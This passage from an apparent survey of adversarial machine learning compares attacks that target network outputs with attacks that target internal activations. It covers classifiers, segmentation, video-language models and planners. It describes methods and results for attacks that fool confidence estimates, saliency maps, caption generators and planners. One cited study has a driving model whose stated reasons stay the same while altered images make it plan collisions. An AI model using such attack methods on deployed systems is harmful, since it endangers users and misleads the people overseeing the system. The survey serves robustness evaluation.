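The state-level attack is useless here as a test of the classifier, because an evaluator who relied on it would call the network robust at a budget where a single step along the margin's gradient flips the label. The attack does raise $h_2$ from 5 to 9, which has no consequences if nothing reads $h_2$. But suppose the network runs in a vehicle with a braking system that stops the vehicle whenever $h_2$ exceeds 8. The state-level attack then triggers the brakes. The output attack flips the label but leaves $h_2$ at 5, so a test based on labels would never reveal the problem.

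The two goals conflict in this example because changes to both inputs count toward one L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the attacker could move to (0.1, 0.9), which flips the label and moves the activations by 4.02. An output attack still wouldn't reach that point, because the margin has no slope along $x_2$ and so the signed step for that input is zero.

### What output attacks leave intact

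In real networks, much of the information about the original picture survives an output attack. Ganeshan and colleagues examined this using feature inversion, which searches for a picture whose activations match a given set. When they inverted activations from a late layer of Inception v3, the result for a picture altered by PGD looked very similar to the result for the clean picture. After their own feature disruptive attack, the inverted picture was barely recognisable.

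Those comparisons are visual and use selected pictures, and the averages over 1,000 pictures are less dramatic. Ganeshan and colleagues measured the cosine distance between clean and altered activations just before the logits, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. On ResNet-152, the distance was 0.37 for PGD with a margin goal, 0.49 for PGD with cross-entropy and 0.81 for the disruptive attack. On Inception v3, the distances were 0.41, 0.51 and 0.55. Output attacks therefore also disturb the last hidden layer, and on Inception v3 cross-entropy PGD disturbed it almost as much as the disruptive attack, which was designed to do so.

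The original label also tends to stay near the top of the ranking. When PGD with the margin goal fooled ResNet-152 at a budget of 4/255, the original label still ranked about 22nd out of 1,000 classes on average. It ranked about 380th after the disruptive attack and about 247th after cross-entropy PGD, so the choice between the margin and cross-entropy goals also mattered a good deal.

Their best evidence comes from a second program that reads the activations, like the braking system in the example. Show and Tell is a caption generator built on Inception v3, whose weights its developers had trained further for two million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked only the original Inception v3, at a budget of 8/255, and gave the altered pictures to the caption generator. They scored the captions with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people:

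| Picture | CIDEr score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 103.2 |
| PGD raising the loss | 48.0 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 47.1 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 49.2 |
| Feature disruptive attack | 4.9 |
| Pure noise | 2.8 |

The output attacks halved the score, but the captions still contained a lot of correct information. After the disruptive attack, the captions were hardly better than those for noise.

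Limited access doesn't fully explain the difference. When Ganeshan and colleagues attacked the caption generator itself, the disruptive attack lowered CIDEr to 4.1, compared with 10.8 for a method that other researchers had designed for caption generators. The two attacks were about equal on a simpler measure of word overlap.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activations of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about pictures. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the activations as a combination of features from a dictionary of about 32,000, of which only five are active at a time on average. They then ran PGD on a picture to make the model name a different class. The attack changed hundreds of features, and those that changed most appeared random and unrelated to either class.

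Rajaram and colleagues could also change the model's description from one class to another by adding a vector directly to the activations, and a combination of only 20 features worked about as well as the full vector. An output attack doesn't have to change the activations in such a simple way, because its objective doesn't depend on which activations produce the new answer.

The finding is preliminary. Rajaram and colleagues used a single prompt, and the altered pictures often stopped working when they changed the prompt. They had also fitted the autoencoder to ordinary captioned pictures, so it may describe unusual activations badly.

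### Wrong confidence with the right label

Many users of a classifier act only on its most confident answers and send the rest to a person. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attack this use. Their method takes one signed step on the probability $p_{\hat y}$ of the class the network already predicts:

$$x' = x \mp \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, p_{\hat y})$$

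The sign is minus when the prediction is right, which lowers the network's confidence, and plus when the prediction is wrong, which raises it. If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The attacker needs the correct labels or another model that predicts them well.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the confidence of EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet network with 77.67 per cent accuracy, without changing any of its predicted labels. The steps averaged 0.65/255. To measure the damage, they took the error rate among the most confident answers and averaged it over every possible cut-off. The attack raised this average from 6.9 to 55.3 per cent. The worst possible value for a network with the same accuracy is 55.8 per cent, which occurs when every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. After the attack, almost all of the most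 confident fifth of the answers would have been wrong.

A standard test of robust accuracy would miss an attack that changes the classifier's confidence but not its labels. Half of the attack is raising confidence in answers that were already wrong, and a standard test doesn't attack those images. Adversarial training didn't give much protection against this attack.

The attack still has an output objective, since it works through the softmax probability. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried it on SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that decides which answers to reject. With one SelectiveNet design, the error rate on accepted answers rose from 0.67 per cent to 7.72 per cent when they attacked the rejecting output directly, and to 8.29 per cent when they attacked the softmax. An objective defined on the component that fails is therefore not always the most effective one.

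### Changed explanations

A saliency map is a picture of which pixels mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shades each pixel by the size of the derivative of the predicted class's logit $S$ with respect to that pixel. A small change δ to the picture affects the logit and the map differently:

$$\text{change in the logit} \approx \nabla_x S \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{change in the gradient} \approx H\delta$$

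Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $S$. In a linear classifier $H$ is zero, so an attacker can change the label but not the map. In a deep network, the change that most alters the map can point in a very different direction from the one that lowers the logit. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) measured the angle between these two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described them as orthogonal.

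Ghorbani and colleagues used PGD with a new goal, such as lowering the importance of the pixels that ranked highest or moving the importance map's centre of mass. The attack keeps the best result that still has the original label. Because the goal is built from a gradient, the attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation while computing the attack, then tested the resulting image on the original network.

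On 512 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 8/255, the attack drastically changed the maps of pixel importance, while the labels stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed. For a picture of a truck, a version of the attack aimed at one region shifted the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. But random noise of the same size displaced, on average, more than 70 per cent of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important. Much of the fragility therefore doesn't depend on an attacker.

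Influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most, were also fragile. In a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, only two of the top five training images remained in the top five, on average, after a one-step attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues add that the map accurately shows the network's sensitivities in each case, since altering the picture really does change them. The fault therefore lies more with the network than with the method of explanation, but a doctor who used the map to decide where to take a biopsy would still be misled.

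### Higher running costs

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, looked for inputs that make a network use as much time and energy as possible. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a ReLU layer normally produces many zeros. An input that switches on more hidden units removes this saving. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes a gradient-based version for images and another that uses a genetic algorithm. Both aim to raise the share of non-zero activations across the layers. The attack's goal is defined on internal states, because the failure itself is a property of the hidden activations.

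The effect was modest on image networks but large on language models, where energy use and response time often rose by a factor of 30. The cause is also different. A language model first splits its text into pieces called tokens, and an odd spelling produces more tokens, which take more computation. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" makes four tokens, but changing one letter raises the count to seven. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's online translator from one millisecond to six seconds.

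Sponge attacks don't always start from a real input. Shumailov and colleagues' genetic algorithm starts from random images, which have no correct label to preserve. By contrast, *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), which extends the attacks to networks whose units communicate in pulses, defines sponge examples as inputs that leave the predicted class unchanged.

### When the picture changes and the network does not respond

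In all these cases, a small change to the input has too large an effect somewhere. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the opposite failure, in which the meaning of a picture changes and the network does not respond. Write $o(x)$ for the class a person would give, and $G(x)$ for the activations at some layer, the logits or the final label. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture $x^*$ with

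$$o(x^*) \ne o(x) \quad \text{and} \quad G(x^*) = G(x)$$

The two-unit network's output behaves this way, with a margin of 0.3 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). If people classified inputs by $x_2$ and put these two in different classes, the network's unchanged answer would be wrong for one of them.

To find pictures that look different but get the same output, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. It turns each picture into as many numbers as the picture contains. The first 1,000 are the ImageNet logits, and the rest aren't used for classification. They combined the logits of one picture with the unused numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5 per cent, against 30.4 for an ordinary ResNet-18.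 A gradient search that matched the logits of two pictures gave approximately the same result on ResNet-152, which can't run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues change a picture's content while keeping fixed the set of logits that decides the answer. They describe this as changing the content "without changing the hidden activations", which is too strong for the reversible network, because two different pictures must differ somewhere in their activations. They also put no limit on the change to the pixels, so their results can't be compared with robust accuracy at a given budget.

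Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the training labels, using others barely lowers the loss. In one test, a classifier had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It was 100 per cent accurate, yet a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A second classifier, trained on the numbers the first one ignored, did not share this weakness in the same region. They therefore propose a training loss that penalises the network for leaving information about the class in the ignored numbers.

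An attack on the margin can't find this kind of failure, because the margin stays the same. A standard robustness test can't find it either, because the test keeps the correct label fixed for every change within the budget.

### Systems where the label is missing or is not the point

Two results from 2026 concern systems that choose actions. Bhosikar and colleagues' block-pushing planner has no class label to attack. It also chooses its actions by sampling 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds, so the attacker has no simple gradient from the goal image to the chosen actions. It is much easier to attack the encoding of the goal image.

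Altering the goal image did almost as much damage as replacing it. The planner succeeded in 18 per cent of episodes when given a clean picture of the false goal, and in 21 per cent when given a picture of the true goal altered within a budget of 8/255. The block ended up nearer the false goal than the true one in 65 per cent of episodes. The planner's built-in alarm compares each camera image with the one the planner predicted, but the planner never predicts the goal image, so the alarm can't detect the change.

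The other system is a driving model that writes a short reason for each plan. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered camera images made the model plan a new collision in 52.6 per cent of 154 scenes while its stated reason stayed the same, word for word. In those scenes, a supervisor who read only the text would have had no warning.

### Whether an internal change is a failure

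If a system is finished and all its outputs are known, an internal change that affects none of them is not a failure. In the two-unit example, a large change in $h_2$ matters only if something uses $h_2$.

Bhosikar and colleagues' own results support the objection. In another of their tasks, a robot has to move a cube. At a budget of 8/255, the attack closed 97 per cent of the squared distance between the true goal's encoding and the false one's, but the success rate fell only from 70 to 53 per cent. In 73 per cent of the episodes, the cube started close enough to the goal to count as a success, so the planner had little left to do. They conclude that misleading the encoder is "necessary but not sufficient" for a catastrophic failure. An attack's effect on the activations is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

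The objection also applies when the evaluator knows which component reads the activations, because they can attack that component's output directly. The argument about perfect search then holds with the component's error in place of the margin, so a state-level goal can do no more than help the search. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack on confidence is an example of such a direct attack. It finds a failure without changing the label, and its goal uses no hidden activations.

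Objectives that target internal states are harder to replace when the evaluator can't access the component that reads the activations, or can't get a useful gradient through it. Ganeshan and colleagues damaged captions without access to the caption generator, and Bhosikar and colleagues misled a planner that chooses by random sampling. Developers also publish trained networks for others to build on, so some of the programs that will read the activations don't exist yet. An evaluator can still measure how far an attacker can move such a network's activations, but a large change only suggests that programs using them may fail. Measuring a failure rate requires connecting one of these programs and counting its errors.

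## Output and internal objectives compared on the same network

In published tests, attacks on hidden activations often beat PGD, but the two usually differ in more than their objective. To isolate the effect of the objective, an evaluator has to run both attacks with the same network, images, perturbation budget, optimiser and number of gradient steps.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both attacks must also get the same number of runs per image, since extra runs help an attack whatever its objective. Trying ten values of a setting has much the same effect as ten restarts.

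The stopping rule also affects the comparison. An objective on hidden activations may not depend on the label, so the attack can push an image across the decision boundary at one step and back again later. If one attack stops at the first wrong label and the other returns only its final image, the first will look stronger. Both attacks should check the label at every step and keep any successful image.

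A comparison of output and hidden-layer objectives should include a margin loss as well as cross-entropy, because a saturated softmax weakens the cross-entropy gradient but affects neither the margin loss nor the hidden-layer objective. If the hidden-layer objective beats cross-entropy but not the margin loss, the evaluator has found only that the softmax is saturated.

Finally, the evaluator should count the images that only one attack fools. Suppose an output attack fools 500 of 1,000 images and a state-level attack fools 450, including 40 that the output attack missed. Together they lower robust accuracy from 50 to 46 per cent, even though the state-level attack fools fewer images on its own. A second run of the output attack from a new starting point would also fool some new images, so the evaluator should compare the 40 with the number that run adds.

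The studies below each miss at least one of these conditions.

### Adding a hidden layer to a strong output attack

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) ran PGD against single hidden layers of seven defended CIFAR-10 networks. The resulting images often fooled the whole network, although ordinary PGD had had little success against most of these defences. They then built an attack, also called LAFEAT, that targets a hidden layer and the output together.

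The attacker freezes the network and trains a small classifier on each residual block, a group of layers with a shortcut around it. The classifier averages each channel of activations over the whole picture and applies one linear layer to get a logit for each class. During the attack, the logits $z_l$ from one of these classifiers are mixed with the network's own logits $z_{\text{out}}$:

$$z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{out}}} + \beta\,\frac{z_l}{m_l}$$

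Here $m_{\text{out}}$ and $m_l$ are the margins of the two sets of logits, and β is the weight on the hidden layer. The attack raises the cross-entropy of the mixture on the correct class. Suppose the picture shows a cat, the network's logits for cat, dog and fox are 6, 4 and 0, and the hidden classifier's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The margins are 2 and 0.1. Dividing each set by its margin gives 3, 2, 0 for the network and 3, 2, 1 for the hidden classifier, and an equal mixture is 3, 2, 0.5. Without the division, the mixture would depend almost entirely on the network's logits.

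If the hidden classifier is already wrong at a given step, the attack targets only the output at that step. It stops as soon as the network's final output is wrong. For most networks the best layer to attack was the last residual block before the output, but for one it was the sixth from the end.

Several other refinements do not involve hidden layers. Dividing the logits by the margin keeps the softmax from saturating. The step size shrinks steadily from twice the budget towards zero, the updates use momentum, and extra runs target each wrong class in turn.

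Yu and colleagues tested the attack on 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. It left a lower accuracy than 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on all 24. These are the percentages of images that six of the CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly at a budget of about 8/255:

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 |
| MMA training | 47.29 | 40.21 | 39.84 |
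| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.24 |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 |
| Manifold regularization | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 |

LAFEAT's gains over PGD are very large on the last four networks, but AutoAttack, which does not target hidden activations, had already achieved nearly all of them. LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack was at most 2.26 points, and between 0.06 and 0.17 points on 16 of the 24 networks. LAFEAT used at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

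Even that small lead isn't all due to the hidden layer. In one ablation, Yu and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks on seven-step PGD examples and attacked each of them with and without the hidden-layer term. In the second network, they had also trained the hidden-layer classifiers on adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under each attack:

| Attack | First network | Second network |
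|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.06 | 47.17 |
| LAFEAT without the hidden layer | 41.21 | 41.50 |
| LAFEAT with the hidden layer | 41.05 | 41.26 |

On the first network, the full attack beat PGD by 6.01 points, of which the hidden layer accounts for 0.16, or 16 images in 10,000. On the second, the full attack's lead was 5.91 points, and the hidden layer accounts for 0.24 of them. Yu and colleagues also conclude that training the hidden layers against attacks makes the whole network more robust, but a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points between two single training runs is weak evidence for this.

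A second ablation looks more favourable to using the hidden layer. Yu and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four refinements (the hidden layer, the rescaled loss, the shrinking step and the extra targets) on 14 defended networks. The attack with all four refinements beat AutoAttack on every network, but removing the hidden layer reduced that to nine. Across the eight pairs of attacks that differed only in the hidden layer, adding it always beat AutoAttack on three to five more networks. They report that, whichever refinements were already in use, adding the hidden layer lowered average accuracy more than adding any of the others.

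The choice of networks in the average helps reconcile the two ablations. The 14 networks include several on which PGD fails badly, such as the one with manifold regularization. On a network like that, anything that restores a usable gradient can lower accuracy by tens of points, and a few such drops dominate the average. A count of wins, by contrast, gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of tens of points. Yu and colleagues also treated the hidden layer and the search over β as a single refinement, so the attacks with a hidden layer had more runs per image.

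Changing the output objective makes a larger difference. In Croce and Hein's earlier tests of four of the same CIFAR-10 networks, replacing cross-entropy with the targeted DLR loss lowered accuracy under attack by 2.2 to 3.6 points. LAFEAT lowered each network's accuracy by about 0.1 points more than the full AutoAttack did.

Using a hidden layer may still make the attack faster. In their comparison closest to equal effort, Yu and colleagues ran untargeted LAFEAT with ten values of β and Auto-PGD on the DLR loss with ten restarts, using 100 steps per run. LAFEAT overtook Auto-PGD's final result after 15 steps on TRADES and after 160 on the slowest of the four networks shown. But the attacks also used different losses and step sizes, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many images only one attack fooled.

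*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls LAFEAT's demands on time and memory "unacceptable", because the attacker has to train new classifiers for every defended network. Yu and colleagues report that, once trained, the classifiers add less than 0.01 per cent to the attack's computation. The objection therefore applies to the training, which matters most to someone who tests many networks once each.

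### Segmentation networks that only seemed robust

An internal objective gives a much larger gain in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked networks that segment street scenes. Each network has a backbone that computes features and a head that turns them into labels.

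Their internal attack, CIRA, works only on the backbone's output $h_b$. It draws a random vector $r$ with entries between 0 and 1 and turns the features towards it. The hybrid attack, CIRA+, adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the pixels:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(x+\delta,\,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(h_b(x+\delta),\, r\big)$$

The random target gives the attack a nonzero gradient at the original image, where an objective based only on distance has zero gradient. Halmosi and Jelasity justify the random target by noting that a random vector in high dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given vector. That holds when the vector's entries are centred on zero, but the entries they use are all positive. The angle between such a vector and one with equal entries is about 30 degrees (a cosine of 0.87). The attack may therefore work by making the features more uniform, much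 as the feature disruptive attack does.

Each network's score is its mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The results are then averaged over the classes. The table gives the scores as percentages, at a budget of 0.03 and after 120 steps. Xu and colleagues developed DDC-AT, an adversarial training method for segmentation, and had published the first two networks as robust.

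| Training | No attack | PGD | Adam, cross-entropy only | Internal only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, half the examples adversarial | 71.70 | 14.28 | 12.96 | 10.89 | 0.53 |
| PGD, half adversarial | 69.00 | 14.66 | 14.83 | 14.38 | 0.72 |
| PGD, all adversarial | 42.47 | 11.32 | 11.19 | 35.09 | 13.79 |
| Hybrid attack, all adversarial | 54.88 | 11.04 | 10.02 | 25.66 | 12.27 |

The third attack is a control, since it uses the hybrid's optimiser without the internal term. On the first two networks, its scores were within 1.4 points of PGD's, so the optimiser doesn't explain why the hybrid reduced the scores almost to zero. On the other two, the hybrid was slightly weaker than PGD, and the internal term alone was far weaker.

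Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that training on half clean and half adversarial pictures masks the gradient in a way that disrupts PGD in particular. The hybrid's success is consistent with this, since the internal term could move the picture out of a region where the cross-entropy gradient is useless, and the cross-entropy term could then cause the misclassification.

The comparison does not include an output objective better suited to segmentation than cross-entropy, which keeps raising the loss at pixels that are already wrong. If a mislabelled pixel gives its correct class a probability of 0.01, the attack pushes that class's logit down with a strength of 0.99. A correctly labelled pixel with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1, though it is the one the attacker still needs to change. Halmosi and Jelasity used DAG, an attack that avoids this problem by considering only the pixels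 still labelled correctly at each step, but only in a separate test of how small a successful change could be. DAG was the most successful of the three attacks in that test on the first two networks.

A year later the same group tried better output goals within a fixed budget (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*). They used ten attacks, all with output goals, and kept the most damaging result for each picture. Several of the attacks, including DAG, ignore pixels that are already misclassified, and another lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct labels. On the street-scene versions of the two half-adversarial networks, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 92.80 to 0.01 per cent and from 92.52 to 0.03 per cent. The mean intersection over union fell to 0.01 and 0.04 per cent, lower than the hybrid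 had brought it.

Ten attacks together use more computation than one, so this result doesn't rank the hybrid against any single output attack. It does show that these failures can be found without an internal objective. The output attacks that the hybrid beat by a wide margin in 2023 all used plain cross-entropy.

### One sound against many clips

VideoLLAMA2 answers questions about video clips using the pictures and the sound. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain and colleagues attacked this model by changing only the sound, and compared objectives applied at different points in the model. The output objective lowers the probability of the correct answer. The encoder objective turns the encoding of the altered sound away from that of the original, and the hidden-state objective does the same for the activations in all 28 layers of the language model. Three other objectives change how much the model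 attends to sound or video.

They did not compute a separate change for each clip. They optimised a single ten-second sound over a set of training clips and added it to every test clip, repeating it where necessary. The success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. These are the rates on two sets of questions, with each sound tested on the set it was trained on:

| Goal | AVQA | Music-AVQA |
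|---|---|---|
| Correct answer less likely | 10.27 | 16.60 |
| Different sound encoding | 89.12 | 89.07 |
| Different hidden states | 15.13 | 55.32 |
| More attention to sound | 56.21 | |
| Less attention to video | 18.72 | |
| Random attention | 17.24 | |
| All six together | 96.03 | |

All these runs had 150 passes through the training clips. On this evidence the encoder goal is almost nine times as effective as the output goal on AVQA, and Hussain and colleagues call the encoder a "critical vulnerability bottleneck". Their own longer runs with the output goal tell a different story:

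| Training clips | Steps | Success of the output goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64.07 |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00 |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15 |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93 |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64 |

The third row is the run in the main comparison. With 500,000 steps, the output goal did better than the encoder goal had. More surprisingly, two runs with only 200,000 steps, one with fewer training clips and one with more, succeeded six to eight times as often as that run, which therefore looks unlucky. Hussain and colleagues note that success rates are sensitive to the starting point, and they fixed the random seed instead of averaging over several.

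Results for the encoder goal were also erratic. In a separate series of runs that continued until the loss stopped improving, the attack succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time at a budget of 0.3 and 73.51 per cent at 1.0, with a dip at 0.7. The dip suggests that the search missed some attacks that were possible within that budget.

The evidence is stronger that the encoder goal needs less noise than the output goal. The sound made with the output goal had about 14 times the energy of the original soundtrack, and the sound made with the encoder goal had about 1.5 times. Neither would count as a small change by the standards used for images. The hidden-state goal's success also depended on which layers it used. On AVQA, its success rate rose from 15.13 to 32.85 per cent when it was restricted to the first ten layers and fell to 2.62 per cent when it was restricted to the last ten.

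The study does not include a margin loss or count the questions on which the attack succeeded with only one objective. It reports the encoder objective's success rate for only one audio-video model, VideoLLAMA2. On Qwen 3 Omni, a similar model, the encoder attack barely changed the encoding, which had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original.

### Networks that iterate to an answer

A deep equilibrium model has one layer, which it applies repeatedly until its activations stop changing. The final activations $z^*$ satisfy $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, where $f$ is the layer and $x$ is the input, and a classifier uses them to predict the class. In practice, a numerical solver searches for $z^*$ in a limited number of iterations.

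The usual gradient for such a model depends only on the end point:

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{\!-\top}\nabla_z L$$

If a layer with one unit, $f(z;x) = 0.5z + x$, starts from $z = 0$ with $x = 1$, repeated application gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The formula gives a slope of 2 with respect to $x$, but if the solver stops after three steps, the state is $1.75x$ and its true slope is 1.75. Signed steps would ignore this difference in size, but with many units the gradient's direction can also be wrong.

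Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found this kind of mismatch in adversarially trained models. Some needed extra iterations to converge, and some never reached a fixed point. When PGD used the standard gradient, predictions from intermediate states were more robust than those from the final state. A designer can exploit this by stopping the solver early, but much of the extra robustness may arise because the attacker's gradient ignores the intermediate states.

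Their remedy is to compute a gradient at an intermediate state. The attacker takes the state after $n$ iterations, applies the layer a few more times in a form that ordinary backpropagation can differentiate, and computes the loss from the result. The attack still tries to raise the loss on the correct label, so it is an output attack with a better gradient, closer to BPDA than to an attack on features.

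Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, tested PGD attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Ten-step PGD with intermediate gradients reduced accuracy more than PGD with the final-state gradient on every model. The difference ranged from 0.91 percentage points (55.18 against 56.09 per cent) to 5.69 (49.22 against 54.91).

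The comparison favours the intermediate-state attack, because its figure is the best from 144 combinations of eight starting states, nine numbers of extra iterations and two update settings. But on the model with the smallest gap, seven of the stronger settings gave between 55.18 and 55.59 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. The models also used the early-stopping defence, so the final-state attack followed the gradient of a state that the model didn't use for its answer.

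On the model with the largest gap, running AutoAttack with the intermediate gradients lowered accuracy further, from 49.22 to 43.79 per cent. AutoAttack's better search and wider choice of output losses so lowered accuracy by about as much as the repaired gradient did. Yang and colleagues did not test an objective defined on the activations themselves, and they don't report which images could be attacked successfully with only one kind of gradient.

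### Is PGD universal?

None of these studies directly tests Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that first-order attacks won't find much higher loss maxima than PGD, because they report errors, not loss values. They are still relevant to the inference that a network trained to withstand PGD will withstand every first-order attack.

The segmentation networks trained on half-adversarial batches are clear counterexamples to the inference, but their gradients were probably masked, and Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples. Yu and colleagues' first network is a closer test because they trained it with Mądry and colleagues' method. Its accuracy was 47.06 per cent under a hundred steps of PGD and 41.21 per cent under a refined attack on its output. The inference therefore overestimated that network's robustness by almost six points, and showing this didn't require an attack on its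 internal states.

In that result, only the hidden layer's further 0.16 points could be evidence for internal objectives, and they may come from the search over β. Giving the output attack the same number of runs and listing the images each version fooled would show which explanation is right for that network.

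## Attacks carried from one network to another

If the attacker searches on the same network they want to fool, targeting a hidden layer can't do better than a perfect search for the lowest margin. This doesn't hold for a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the change on one network, the source, and uses it against another, the victim. The change that most damages the source may do little to the victim, so targeting a hidden layer might work better than a perfect search for the source's lowest margin. Transfer matters in practice because most deployed systems don't reveal their gradients.

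### Why one change fools several networks

Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for six digit classifiers and fed each set to the other five. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of altered digits that each victim misclassified. The autoencoder classifier uses features from a network trained to compress and rebuild digits.

| Source | Average change | Victim: no hidden layer | Victim: two layers of 100 | Victim: two layers of 200 | Victim: autoencoder |
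|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 0.062 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| No hidden layer, heavy weight penalty | 0.14 | 71.9 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 34.4 |
| Two layers of 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Two layers of 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Most of these rates are modest. Examples made against the heavily penalised classifier fooled other networks most often. They also needed the largest changes, but size alone doesn't explain their success. Noise twice as large fooled the network with two layers of 100 on only 5 per cent of digits, while the calculated changes fooled it on 48 per cent.

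They also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the training digits. The second network misclassified 5.9 per cent of the examples made for the first, compared with 2.1 per cent of unaltered test digits. When they enlarged the changes from 0.062 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43 per cent, while noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7 per cent. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the source network's decision boundary, and the victim network's boundary often seems to lie slightly farther away.

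An attack can carry over between two networks that agree only loosely. Take the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, whose score an attacker could shift by 0.96 within 8/255. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, and 60 per cent of them have the same sign as the corresponding weights in the first. The same change shifts the second score by 0.96 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.19, which is a fifth of the effect on the first classifier but still eleven times the typical effect of a random change.

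Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that attacks carry over between networks because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns, so reversing one of them fools every network that relies on it. To test this, the researchers altered each training image towards another class, relabelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the alterations must have included patterns that really do go with those classes.

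The low rates in the table suggest that not every adversarial change consists of shared patterns. Tramèr and colleagues give a more geometric account of transfer. As Inkawhich and colleagues summarise it, different networks have similar decision boundaries, even along arbitrary directions.

### Attacks that fit the source too closely

An attack that fools the source network more often can transfer less well to the victim. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and test them under one protocol. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures using ResNet-50 as the source, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for iterative attacks. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2 per cent of the pictures, and iterative FGSM fooled it on 99.6 per cent. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, one-step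 FGSM succeeded more often, at 54.6 per cent compared with 36.5 per cent for the iterative version.

The usual explanation for why extra steps can make an attack transfer less well is that the attack overfits to the source model. Each step follows the source's loss surface more closely, including curves that the victim's loss surface doesn't share, and uses part of the perturbation budget on them.

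Attacks that stop near the source model's decision boundary transfer even worse. Huang and colleagues ran a targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L-infinity budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. The attack cut the ResNet's accuracy to 7.3 per cent, but DenseNet-121 kept an accuracy of 84.4 per cent and GoogLeNet 90.6 per cent. Twenty steps of iterative FGSM reduced the accuracy of those two models to 45.8 and 58.6 per cent.

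### Repairs that keep an output goal

Momentum makes each step depend on all the gradients so far:

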